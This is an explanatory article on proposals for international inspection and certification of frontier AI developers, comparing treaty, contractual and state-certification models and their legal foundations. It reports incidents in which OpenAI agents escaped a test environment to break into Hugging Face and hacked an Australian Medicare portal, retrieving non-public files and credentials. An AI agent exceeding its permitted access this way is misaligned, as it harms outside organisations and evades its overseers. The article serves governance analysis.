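# International inspection and certification of individual AI developers

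## What direct inspection of an AI developer means

International inspection of AI developers is the examination of private AI companies by a body that acts for more than one state. It is direct when the body deals with the company itself. Its staff write to the company, visit its offices, examine its computer systems and report what they find. In most international oversight, an organisation of states deals with governments, and each government answers for the firms on its territory. For AI, direct inspection is still mostly a proposal, although model providers already report serious incidents straight to the European Commission under the EU's AI Act. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the Commission had confirmed receiving such a report from OpenAI.

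### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Definitions of the frontier vary; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A developer's home state is the state whose law governs it and where it normally has its main staff and computers.

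An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a combination of verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. Putting a thousand hard questions to a public chatbot is an evaluation of the product, but it is not an audit because it uses only what the public can see. Most outside testers today are in roughly that position, since they can query the model and read its outputs but cannot examine its internals.

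Inspection means entering a developer's premises, examining its logs and interviewing its staff. Inspectors may do this without a standard to check against, for instance when they want to find out what happened after an accident. A contracted auditor may read the same files as an inspector, but the inspector has the legal power to continue if the company objects.

A certificate is a formal, revocable statement that a developer or a model has met a standard. It needs a pass mark, which mostly doesn't exist for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of rules outside the leading AI powers, reports that these jurisdictions have converged on requiring tests but mostly haven't defined what counts as passing. Even a sound certificate can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software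 around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse or return for review when the facts they are based on change.

"Supranational" is narrower than "international". A typical international organisation binds the governments that joined it, and its decisions bind a company only after a government has acted on them. A supranational body makes decisions that bind companies or people inside its member states without further action by those states. The European Commission is the standard example.

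### Why the question arises for AI

There are very few companies to inspect. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that international governance could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. He also compared the AI and nuclear supply chains. Each of the goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of states that controls nuclear exports) has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have 1 to 3. An inspectorate could plausibly know every such firm by name, which would be impossible with food factories. Belfield acknowledges that his estimate assumes AI progress will keep depending on huge, visible, expensive clusters of chips. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites ended that dependence, the list of companies would grow and his case would weaken.

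A developer can sell access to a model in many countries at once over the internet, so customs officers cannot take a sample at a port. A state whose citizens use the model therefore depends on checks made by others, usually the developer's home state. Two governments regularly test models before release, the United Kingdom through its AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, asks why the assurance available to those two should not be available to the other 191 states.

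The two have less authority than the question suggests, since both test under voluntary agreements with the developers. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

Other countries depend on a developer's home state for access to its models as well as for safety. In mid-2026, by Accascina's account, the White House took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone through an export control, a legal limit on sharing technology abroad or, in some cases, with foreign nationals at home. Two weeks later the Commerce Department released the model to about a hundred institutions, all American. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* similarly concluded from the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight.

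Two incidents in 2026 turned direct inspection from an academic topic into a diplomatic one. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI then asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the event, but only the days from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That limit matters because OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks before the breach. The public knows of these signs from the company's own technical report, which *OpenAI saw warning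 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarises.

The other incident happened earlier but became public later. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an address for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, so part of the delay occurred within the Australian government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the earlier part of the delay: "It took until September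 10 before there was any notification at all."

Australia also had to trust OpenAI's account of much of what happened. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. Its later public statement, as relayed by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia searched its own server logs, but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had set out to do in California, and Australian officials got access to it by scheduling a call. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

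Foreign inspectors probably would not have been better at detecting the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Information Age reports that the wider review involved about 50 petabytes of data, some 7,000 dedicated graphics processors and a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, which no visiting team could match. An outside authority might have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but a duty to report would do that without inspection. The stronger argument for inspecting the developer itself is that both incidents involved an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Examiners who see only products on their way to market would have had no occasion to look at it.

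### One company under three arrangements

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has its head office and engineers in State A, its main computers in State B, and customers in sixty countries. One of its agents has broken into a hospital network in one of those countries. An international body wants the logs of the run and an hour to interview the engineers who set it up.

Under direct inspection, the body writes to Larkfield, and the company itself answers. If it cooperates, it hands over the logs and arranges the interviews. Whether Larkfield may refuse depends on why it was obliged to answer. If it only signed an agreement, it can decline or let the agreement expire. If the body is supranational and State A is a member, refusal breaks the law and Larkfield is penalised. Accascina proposes the contractual version, with a small standing evaluation unit at the United Nations and an invitation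 to developers to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington. He concedes that this would be difficult because the developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and neither government has shown much interest in opening its laboratories. Governments can also obstruct an inspection of Larkfield even though the request goes to the company. State A can forbid the engineers to discuss their work with foreigners, and State B can refuse visas to the inspectors who want to see the machines.

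In state-mediated inspection, by contrast, the international body writes to the government of State A, which has a treaty duty to cooperate, and a ministry or regulator replies. The regulator may collect the logs itself and pass them on, or bring the international inspectors to Larkfield's office. Larkfield can resist its own regulator in domestic courts, but only State A can refuse the international body, because the request went to the government. To inspect the computers, the body must send a second request to State B, which may not have joined the treaty. If the body finds something wrong, its complaint is against a government rather than Larkfield. Belfield's International AI Agency would mainly work this way. It would harmonise and monitor national regimes for frontier AI, and in a later phase try out audits and inspections of data centres.

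People sometimes confuse the two arrangements because inspectors may enter the same building in both. Accascina cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for examining AI laboratories. The agency's staff do work inside plants that handle nuclear material, but they are there because states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. An inspector's presence in a private building therefore doesn't make the inspection direct.

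Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* models jurisdictional certification on the bodies that oversee states' rules for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Under this system, the international body does not deal with Larkfield. Its assessors ask State A for its AI statutes and for evidence that the regulator enforces them. State A can refuse, but it then goes without a certificate and may lose trade. The assessors consider Larkfield's break-in only to judge how well State A's regulator handled it. The country with the damaged hospital learns whether State A's system of oversight meets the international standard, but it may never see the logs.

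### Four tests of directness

Real arrangements seldom match any of these outlines exactly, and "direct" is a matter of degree. Four tests place a given scheme:

1. Who grants entry? It may be the company, by contract; the home state, by permission; or a law that leaves neither of them the choice.
2. Who receives the findings? A report that stops at the developer's own engineers may improve the model, but it gives a foreign government nothing to act on.
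3. Who can impose a consequence? The range runs from a fine or a ban on sales, through the loss of a certificate, down to publishing an unwelcome report.
4. Who can veto? This takes in anybody able to stop an inspection, narrow it, or keep a site or a document out of it, including governments that are not party to the arrangement.

The examination of the Hugging Face break-in does well on the second test, because METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis that any government could read. It does poorly on the others, because OpenAI granted the access and chose the dates, and the two organizations could do nothing to the company beyond publishing.

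OpenAI's more recent contracts with four evaluators give them much deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may receive, among other things, saved versions of unfinished models, source code and training data, and may talk with the responsible engineers. An evaluator who works inside a developer in this way over a long period is called an embedded evaluator. But the four tests do not measure depth of access. OpenAI still grants access one evaluation at a time, and Goodfire, one of the four firms, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), that an evaluator who signs a contract with the company under examination may have a conflict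 of interest.

AISI's tests of American models are an in-between case. A public agency deals directly with foreign companies, without going through their government, and a government receives the results. But the agency acts for one state and tests with the companies' consent.

The veto deserves the most suspicion of the four because it can undo good answers to the other three. Even if the body that wants Larkfield's logs has a statutory right of entry, can publish what it finds and can fine the company, State A may still hold a national-security exclusion, which lets a state keep a site, an activity or a piece of information out of an inspection. State A may then decide that the exclusion covers the training run. If State B never joined, it needs no such clause, because the servers are on its soil and its police control access to the site.

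## Proposed bodies and who would control them

Most of the proposed bodies, including some that their sponsors or the press call global, would let a developer's home state keep its veto. They differ more in whom they would examine. Some would send examiners to companies, while others would assess governments. The most detailed proposal for assessing governments deliberately leaves companies uncertified.

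### A treaty agency on the nuclear model

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of Superintelligence*, an early call for an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect AI systems and require audits. A few months later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) raised two objections to an AI agency of this kind. First, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. Second, when the IAEA finds a violation, it can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where the process is highly political and probably too slow for AI.

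The United States and China host most frontier developers, so they correspond to the nuclear-armed states, which are exempt from mandatory nuclear inspections. An AI agency that copied this exemption would inspect only developers in other countries and leave out the main developers it was meant to inspect. The United States and China also each have a veto in the Security Council.

Accascina takes more hope from the same history. In 1953 two rival powers held most of the nuclear technology and a joint arrangement looked impossible, yet the IAEA was operating four years later because, he argues, both sides came to prefer being visible to each other. That may explain why the agency exists, but not whom it inspects. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb. They see no equally clear common interest among the great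 powers over AI, although they allow that all of them want to avoid a global catastrophe and to keep small groups from threatening them. A bargain on those terms would produce inspections of newcomers, which might be worth having, but it would not give inspectors access to laboratories in California.

Accascina's own first step avoids the need for a great-power bargain by asking developers to volunteer. The UN would give his small evaluation unit a mandate through UN80, its current reform programme, and would run it with existing staff and facilities, such as those of its International Computing Centre. He notes that developers already submit models for voluntary testing because this gives them a credential to cite. A UN credential would give the same assurance to governments other than those of the US and UK, and might save developers from negotiating a separate deal with each country. This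 incentive depends on other governments accepting the UN's tests in place of their own, and Accascina names none that has offered to do so. He also proposes no penalty for developers that decline testing or do badly.

Belfield's International AI Agency is named after the IAEA but would oversee national regulators. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar any state without a certified regime from importing the advanced chips that large training runs need. Like the IAEA, the agency would both monitor safeguards and spread research and access. Belfield proposes that it grow in five phases out of the network of national AI safety institutes, with trial inspections of data centres only in the fifth. He expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to establish. He also estimates that the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold by 2030, so inspections might begin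 long after the systems they were meant to cover had been built.

The threat to withhold chips would also work least well against the United States, because Belfield bases it on existing export controls, in which Washington has taken the lead. It would work best against states that depend on American permission.

### Altman's forum and Amodei's agency

OpenAI's leaders have since said less about inspection and more about coordination. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Altman still thought at the summit that the world might need "something like an IAEA", and stressed that it should react quickly. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in May OpenAI supported a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit*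 that an international organisation should help coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, but they gave it no power to inspect anyone.

That omission matters because a joint slowdown is hard to maintain without inspection. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said this year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. Each would need to know that the others had slowed too. Outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train their models, so a company could announce a pause and keep training.

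By the G7 summit in mid-June, the organisation had become a forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits the idea to Altman and describes a body, possibly led by the United States, that would set global standards for advanced models. The version leaders discussed there no longer included China, according to the business news site PYMNTS, which compared it to a NATO for AI. Altman gave his own account in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others, who would agree standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

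Altman also wants the forum to act as a check on the laboratories, but access to models is a poor instrument for that, because a country that breaks the rules can lose access to OpenAI's models while OpenAI itself can't. A forum led by Washington, with American technology as its main reward, could discipline customers much more easily than suppliers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

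Amodei has proposed a new US agency to oversee AI, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. SiliconANGLE calls this more prescriptive than Altman's forum. Because the agency would be national, foreign governments would receive its findings only if the US government chose to share them. The two proposals differ mainly over who should hold binding power, and both bodies could exist at once, as in aviation, where an international organisation sets minimum standards above the FAA. OpenAI's domestic plan leads to much the same division of labour. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which OpenAI published five days before the essay by Altman and Pachocki, proposes a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Under either company's plan, an American agency would carry out the examinations.

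### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis published a more specific plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes an American body. The United States would set it up, federal authorities would oversee it, and its eventual power would be over the American market. He offers it as a "starting point" for shared international standards but doesn't say how other states would join. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* misleadingly introduced the body as a new international watchdog, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) used a similar phrase.

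Demis Hassabis proposes an AI body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Developers would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

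Developers, the body's board and the federal government would share control. The developers would supply most of the money, which Hassabis thinks is necessary to attract first-rate staff and pay for large-scale testing. They would also advise on the early tests, until the body could write its own and keep them secret from the companies. Axios reports that he wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, while Hassabis's own text asks for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would be the federal overseer, which would mean a securities regulator supervising tests for help with biological weapons. The article explains that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body.

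Hassabis says the plan could still apply to frontier models from any country, so a French or Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to satisfy a foreign examiner. This would be close to direct inspection, though by one state's body. Hassabis does not give other governments seats on the board or a right to the results, so Australia's health ministry, for example, might learn only that a model had passed. A review before release would also have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

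*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) would give allied governments a slightly larger role. It proposes that Congress create a security review agency with a path toward mutual recognition, under which allies would accept one another's reviews. The agency would be a public authority with safeguards against capture by AI companies, so it would not need their money or consent. It would still be American, and only allies could take part in mutual recognition.

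### Private certifiers, national institutes and joint laboratories

In forestry, private bodies already certify companies across borders without a treaty. According to Trager and colleagues, the Forest Stewardship Council writes standards for responsible logging, and more than forty certification bodies audit companies and their projects against them. A separate organisation, Assurance Services International, audits the certification bodies. The Council's highest decision-making body has three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, with equal voting power so that the timber industry can't easily take over the standards.

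An audit-standards board for AI could copy this structure. It would write the standard and accredit audit firms, which developers would then hire. It could begin work quickly because no parliament would have to ratify anything. However, AI developers may have less to gain from certification than forestry companies do. Certified wood can sell for more, and a buyer who cares about certification can choose another supplier. Customers of frontier AI have perhaps half a dozen suppliers and may badly need the most capable model, whether or not its developer is certified. The developer would also still control auditors' access, and its home state could still forbid it to show foreign auditors anything sensitive.

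*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the examiners would be public bodies. Any developer training a model above a set threshold of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model, the developer's information security and its management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, a stronger consequence than any in the companies' plans. Control would depend on which institute examined which company. If CAISI alone audited American developers, other members would have to trust the US government's findings. If Britain's AISI or a committee of institutes could order a pause in California, the network would be a supranational body, and the United States would have to accept foreign authority over its largest companies,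 which it has never granted to its allies in this field.

The threshold determines how many companies would be inspected. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals that set it anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute. Belfield puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Even the highest threshold would therefore have included GPT-4, and the lowest is 20,000 times smaller than Belfield's figure. An inspectorate with a low threshold would have to cover far more than the five to ten companies that make direct inspection look manageable.

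Some proposed treaties would bar private developers from training the largest models, leaving no companies to inspect at that scale. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Another would reserve training above 10<sup>24</sup> for a multinational consortium. The struggle for control would then shift to the joint laboratory's board, which would control both the most dangerous models and the rules for them.

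### The case for certifying states

Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organisation would certify states, "not firms or AI projects", against minimum standards agreed with national regulators. In one version, a country would need to require licences for frontier models above a compute threshold, for the companies that train them, and for large data centres. The national regulator would issue the licences and deal with the companies.

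Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export chips and other inputs to it. Trager and colleagues suggest making it a condition of certification that a country has these restrictions in its law. Treaty enforcement usually fails because punishing an offender is costly and each member would rather leave it to the others. With the restrictions already in law, members would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of one or two large markets could cause the whole system to collapse.

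Trager and colleagues leave control of the organisation fairly open. It might belong to the UN, or be an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and they suggest a similar rule for AI because powerful states may not join a body that gives them no extra influence. The table compares their organisation with the other main designs on the four tests of directness.

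| Design | Who grants entry | Who receives the findings | What follows from a bad result | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN evaluation unit (Accascina) | The developer, by agreement | The UN | No penalty proposed | The developer and its home state |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | The home state | The agency | The state loses chip imports | The home state |
| US-led forum (Altman) | Not specified | The forum's members | Loss of access to the technology | Probably the United States |
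| Standards body (Hassabis) | The developer at first, later US rules | The body and US agencies | Exclusion from the US market | The United States |
| Network of institutes (Scholefield and colleagues) | A treaty | National institutes | A pause in development | Any state that stays out |
| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues) | The home state | The organisation, about the state's regulation | Trade restrictions on the state | The home state, at the price of its certificate |

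Trager and colleagues would keep international staff away from the companies mainly because sensitive information could leak through inspectors. To judge whether a frontier system is safe, inspectors would probably need to see how its developer built it, including the algorithms, the handling of the data and the settings of the training run. They could pass this on deliberately or by accident, and hackers could steal their files. States that lag behind would have a motive to place people in the inspectorate, as is widely believed to have happened at the IAEA. Instead, a national regulator would collect the sensitive information at home and give the international body only what it needed to assess the regulator.

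They also argue that a national authority can act on a violation faster than an international body that has to refer it elsewhere. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims, and trade pressure gives states a reason to comply. The organisation would offer to monitor companies in countries too small to build a regulator, but only at the home state's request, and the home state would impose any penalty.

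The precedents are encouraging but hard to interpret. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' oversight of their airlines, and accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of that drop. The Financial Action Task Force does a similar job for rules against money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether less money was laundered.

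### When one country hosts most of the developers

These precedents involve industries spread over many countries. In aviation, nearly every state has airlines that want to land in other states, and the FAA can bar a country's carriers from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Frontier AI is much more concentrated. Private AI investment in 2022 was $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China and about $4 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures reproduced by Trager and colleagues.

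Their argument about secrets still holds under this concentration and is in one respect stronger, because a state that hosts most of the valuable secrets has the most to lose from a leak. But the firewall also becomes harder for outsiders to trust. With several leading states, each regulator would have enough expertise to notice problems with another's assurances, whereas with only one, everyone who fully understood the technology would work for the companies or their government. Trager and colleagues foresee part of this problem in setting standards, where the organisation might have to consider a rule that a state recommends without explaining why it is needed. They also quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company and doubted that a notice from the owner of the house would be as credible. They use his remark to recommend international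 monitoring to states that want it, but it applies at least as well to a home state that never asks for monitoring.

The risk of leaks doesn't rule out every foreign examiner either. AISI, a close ally's agency, already tests American models under a voluntary arrangement. That doesn't show that Washington would tolerate Chinese inspectors, or let inspectors from any country see the training code. But it suggests that the amount an inspector has to see matters, and that some tests require access to fewer secrets than others. In discussing standards, Trager and colleagues likewise say that a regulator can check whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how the developer trained it.

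The weakest part of the case today is its openly stated assumption that the leading AI states will have working regulators to certify. In 2023 that seemed likely. In June 2026 the US president ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a review giving the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the process had no published criteria or defined timelines, and the White House said it would keep the framework secret. A secret process that rests on pressure from the White House would give the International AI Organisation's assessors no statute to read and no evidence of enforcement.

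Congress could change this, though probably not soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 midterm elections, Wiblin thinks an AI bill might well get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But the president opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so even if they all voted together they would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better chances for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress. A home state with a few such laws might earn a partial certificate, but its regulator would still lack the licensing powers in the proposal.

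National authorities can act quickly. Rasser recounts that the Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic at the end of a 24-hour scramble, after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. But Anthropic said the order gave no specifics about the security concern, and outsiders still don't know whether anyone had independently confirmed the claim. An international body would have been slower, but it might have checked the claim first, and it would have had more reason to consider the foreign customers who lost access to the models that day.

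Trade leverage suffers most from the concentration of AI development. In aviation, the threat of losing landing rights works because the loss hurts the airlines' home country far more than it hurts travellers, who can book with another carrier. If Japan or Brazil refused AI from an uncertified United States, it would lose access to many of the best models, and perhaps also to ordinary goods that American companies had designed with them. Trager and colleagues admit that states would find software harder to control at the border than physical products. With export restrictions, the United States would be the country cutting others off.

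A group of importing countries would have more influence, and it might do better to put pressure on companies than on the US government. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. A developer that needs revenue from those markets could agree to an audit even if its government refused to join any certification scheme. Trager and colleagues discuss a similar idea, making inspection of companies a condition of trade. They warn that this would probably be controversial because it tries to apply one country's law inside another, and that it could make certification of states less attractive. Their warning is weaker where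 the main home state has no regulator to certify, because the importers would give up very little.

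## Where a legal right to inspect a company can come from

International organisations have no general authority over companies. A state can legislate on almost anything, but an organisation has only the powers its members gave it. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1996, when the World Health Organization asked whether the use of nuclear weapons would be lawful. The court declined to answer because the organisation's mandate covered the health effects of such weapons but not their legality. Courts sometimes find that an organisation has implied powers because it needs them to do its work. In 1949 the same court advised that the United Nations could claim compensation when its staff were killed on duty, although the UN Charter doesn't mention such claims. A court would have to go much further to imply a power to enter a private laboratory.

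In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that, under international law, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. The same limit applies to an organisation acting for several states. An international inspector therefore needs the consent of the United States to search an office, compel an engineer to testify or seize a server in California, but generally not to email the company questions.

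A company's agreement to an inspection isn't always enough, because the inspectors may also need permission from the state where it takes place. Under Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, anyone who performs an official act for a foreign authority in Switzerland without permission, or helps someone do so, can be imprisoned for up to three years. If a Swiss company invited foreign officials to take formal evidence from its staff without that permission, both the company and the officials could face prosecution.

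Other states cannot agree to inspections on the home state's behalf, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. The UN Security Council can impose inspections on an unwilling state, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision. An inspectorate for AI companies therefore needs another way to get consent. It could sign contracts with the companies, or rely on a treaty that governments carry out through their own laws. It could also belong to a supranational system that states have already joined, or control something that companies may use only under a contract with it.

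### A contract with the company

A contract is the quickest arrangement to set up, because no parliament has to approve it. The developer agrees to let the inspection body's staff test its models, read certain records or interview certain people, and the body has only the powers the agreement gives it.

If the developer then refuses, the body can publish the refusal, end the agreement or claim damages. Damages are of little use, since the body loses no money when a developer refuses an inspection. The agreement could instead set a sum in advance for the developer to pay, or let arbitrators order the developer to admit the inspectors. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in most countries to enforce arbitral awards. But the United States and China both apply it only to disputes they consider commercial, and an agreement about safety inspections might not qualify. Courts may also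 refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy.

The main weakness of a contract is that the company can leave it, and it has the most reason to do so after inspectors find something serious. A contract also can't release the developer from its home state's criminal law, so an engineer who showed controlled technology to a foreign inspector would still violate export controls.

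Companies have accepted self-reporting, which is lighter than inspection, with little trouble. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched a system for companies to report how their practices compare with the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* calls the system the first international tool of its kind and stresses that it is voluntary. According to African Eye Report's *OECD Launches Global Framework*, the OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April 2025 and has accepted others on a rolling basis since, with optional annual updates. Twenty organisations had sent reports by the time the OECD published its first analysis.

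The framework shows that an international organisation can deal directly with developers if it asks only for what they are willing to disclose. It does not give the OECD the right to enter a company or examine the records behind its answers, and a company can stop reporting without breaking the law.

National law can make such promises more binding than they look. From 2000, American companies could publicly declare under the Safe Harbor scheme that they followed a set of European privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the US Federal Trade Commission treated false declarations as deceptive business conduct and took action against companies that made them. A developer that lied in its OECD report, or in a public statement about an inspection contract, might face a similar claim. However, an American agency would have to be willing to bring the case, which would punish the developer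 for lying but would not give inspectors access to its laboratory.

Researchers who recommend voluntary codes usually do so because they expect treaties to take too long. Scholefield and colleagues report that these researchers cite great-power rivalry, different regulatory approaches in the United States, China and the EU, and slow ratification. These are good reasons to begin with contracts, but they don't make a contract enforceable against a company that has changed its mind.

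### A treaty carried out by national law

For treaty inspectors to enter a private company, each member state must pass a law that requires companies to admit them and gives an official the power to enforce it. Governments admit inspectors to private chemical plants this way. If a company refuses, the national authorities can obtain a warrant, impose a fine or prosecute. If the authorities do nothing, the international body can only bring a complaint against the state, as in any state-mediated inspection.

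States could agree on general obligations first and add detailed protocols later, as in the proposals for a framework convention that Scholefield and colleagues describe. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention, in 2024. It relies on each member's own oversight bodies and does not provide for international inspectors. A protocol on inspection would be a separate agreement, which any member could decline to join.

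The hardest legal questions about this method arise in the United States, because companies there can challenge an inspection in court and judges have strong views on searches and foreign authority. None of the leading cases forbids international inspection, but together they restrict how Congress could arrange it.

Congress would have to pass a statute to implement the treaty before foreign inspectors could force an American company to admit them. The precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals, including a man on death row in Texas, because the police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation to comply, but held that the ruling did not bind Texas's courts without an act of Congress,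 even though the president had ordered them to follow it.

The statute would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one. He could get it without evidence that the business had broken a rule, as long as he showed a judge that he had chosen the business under a general and neutral plan. Annual inspections of every developer above a certain size would probably meet this standard for an administrative warrant. So would an inspection after a serious incident, when there is specific evidence to show the judge.

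Congress can allow inspections without a warrant in industries that have long been closely supervised. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and held that a hotel must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before it has to give police its guest register. Frontier AI has almost no history of federal supervision, so developers could expect at least the same opportunity before they had to hand over training logs. This would delay inspectors, perhaps by days if the company fought the demand, and the company could use the time to prepare.

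It is less clear whether the Fourth Amendment would bind an international inspector acting alone. In practice, federal officials would obtain the warrant and accompany the inspector, so a court would almost certainly treat the visit as a government search.

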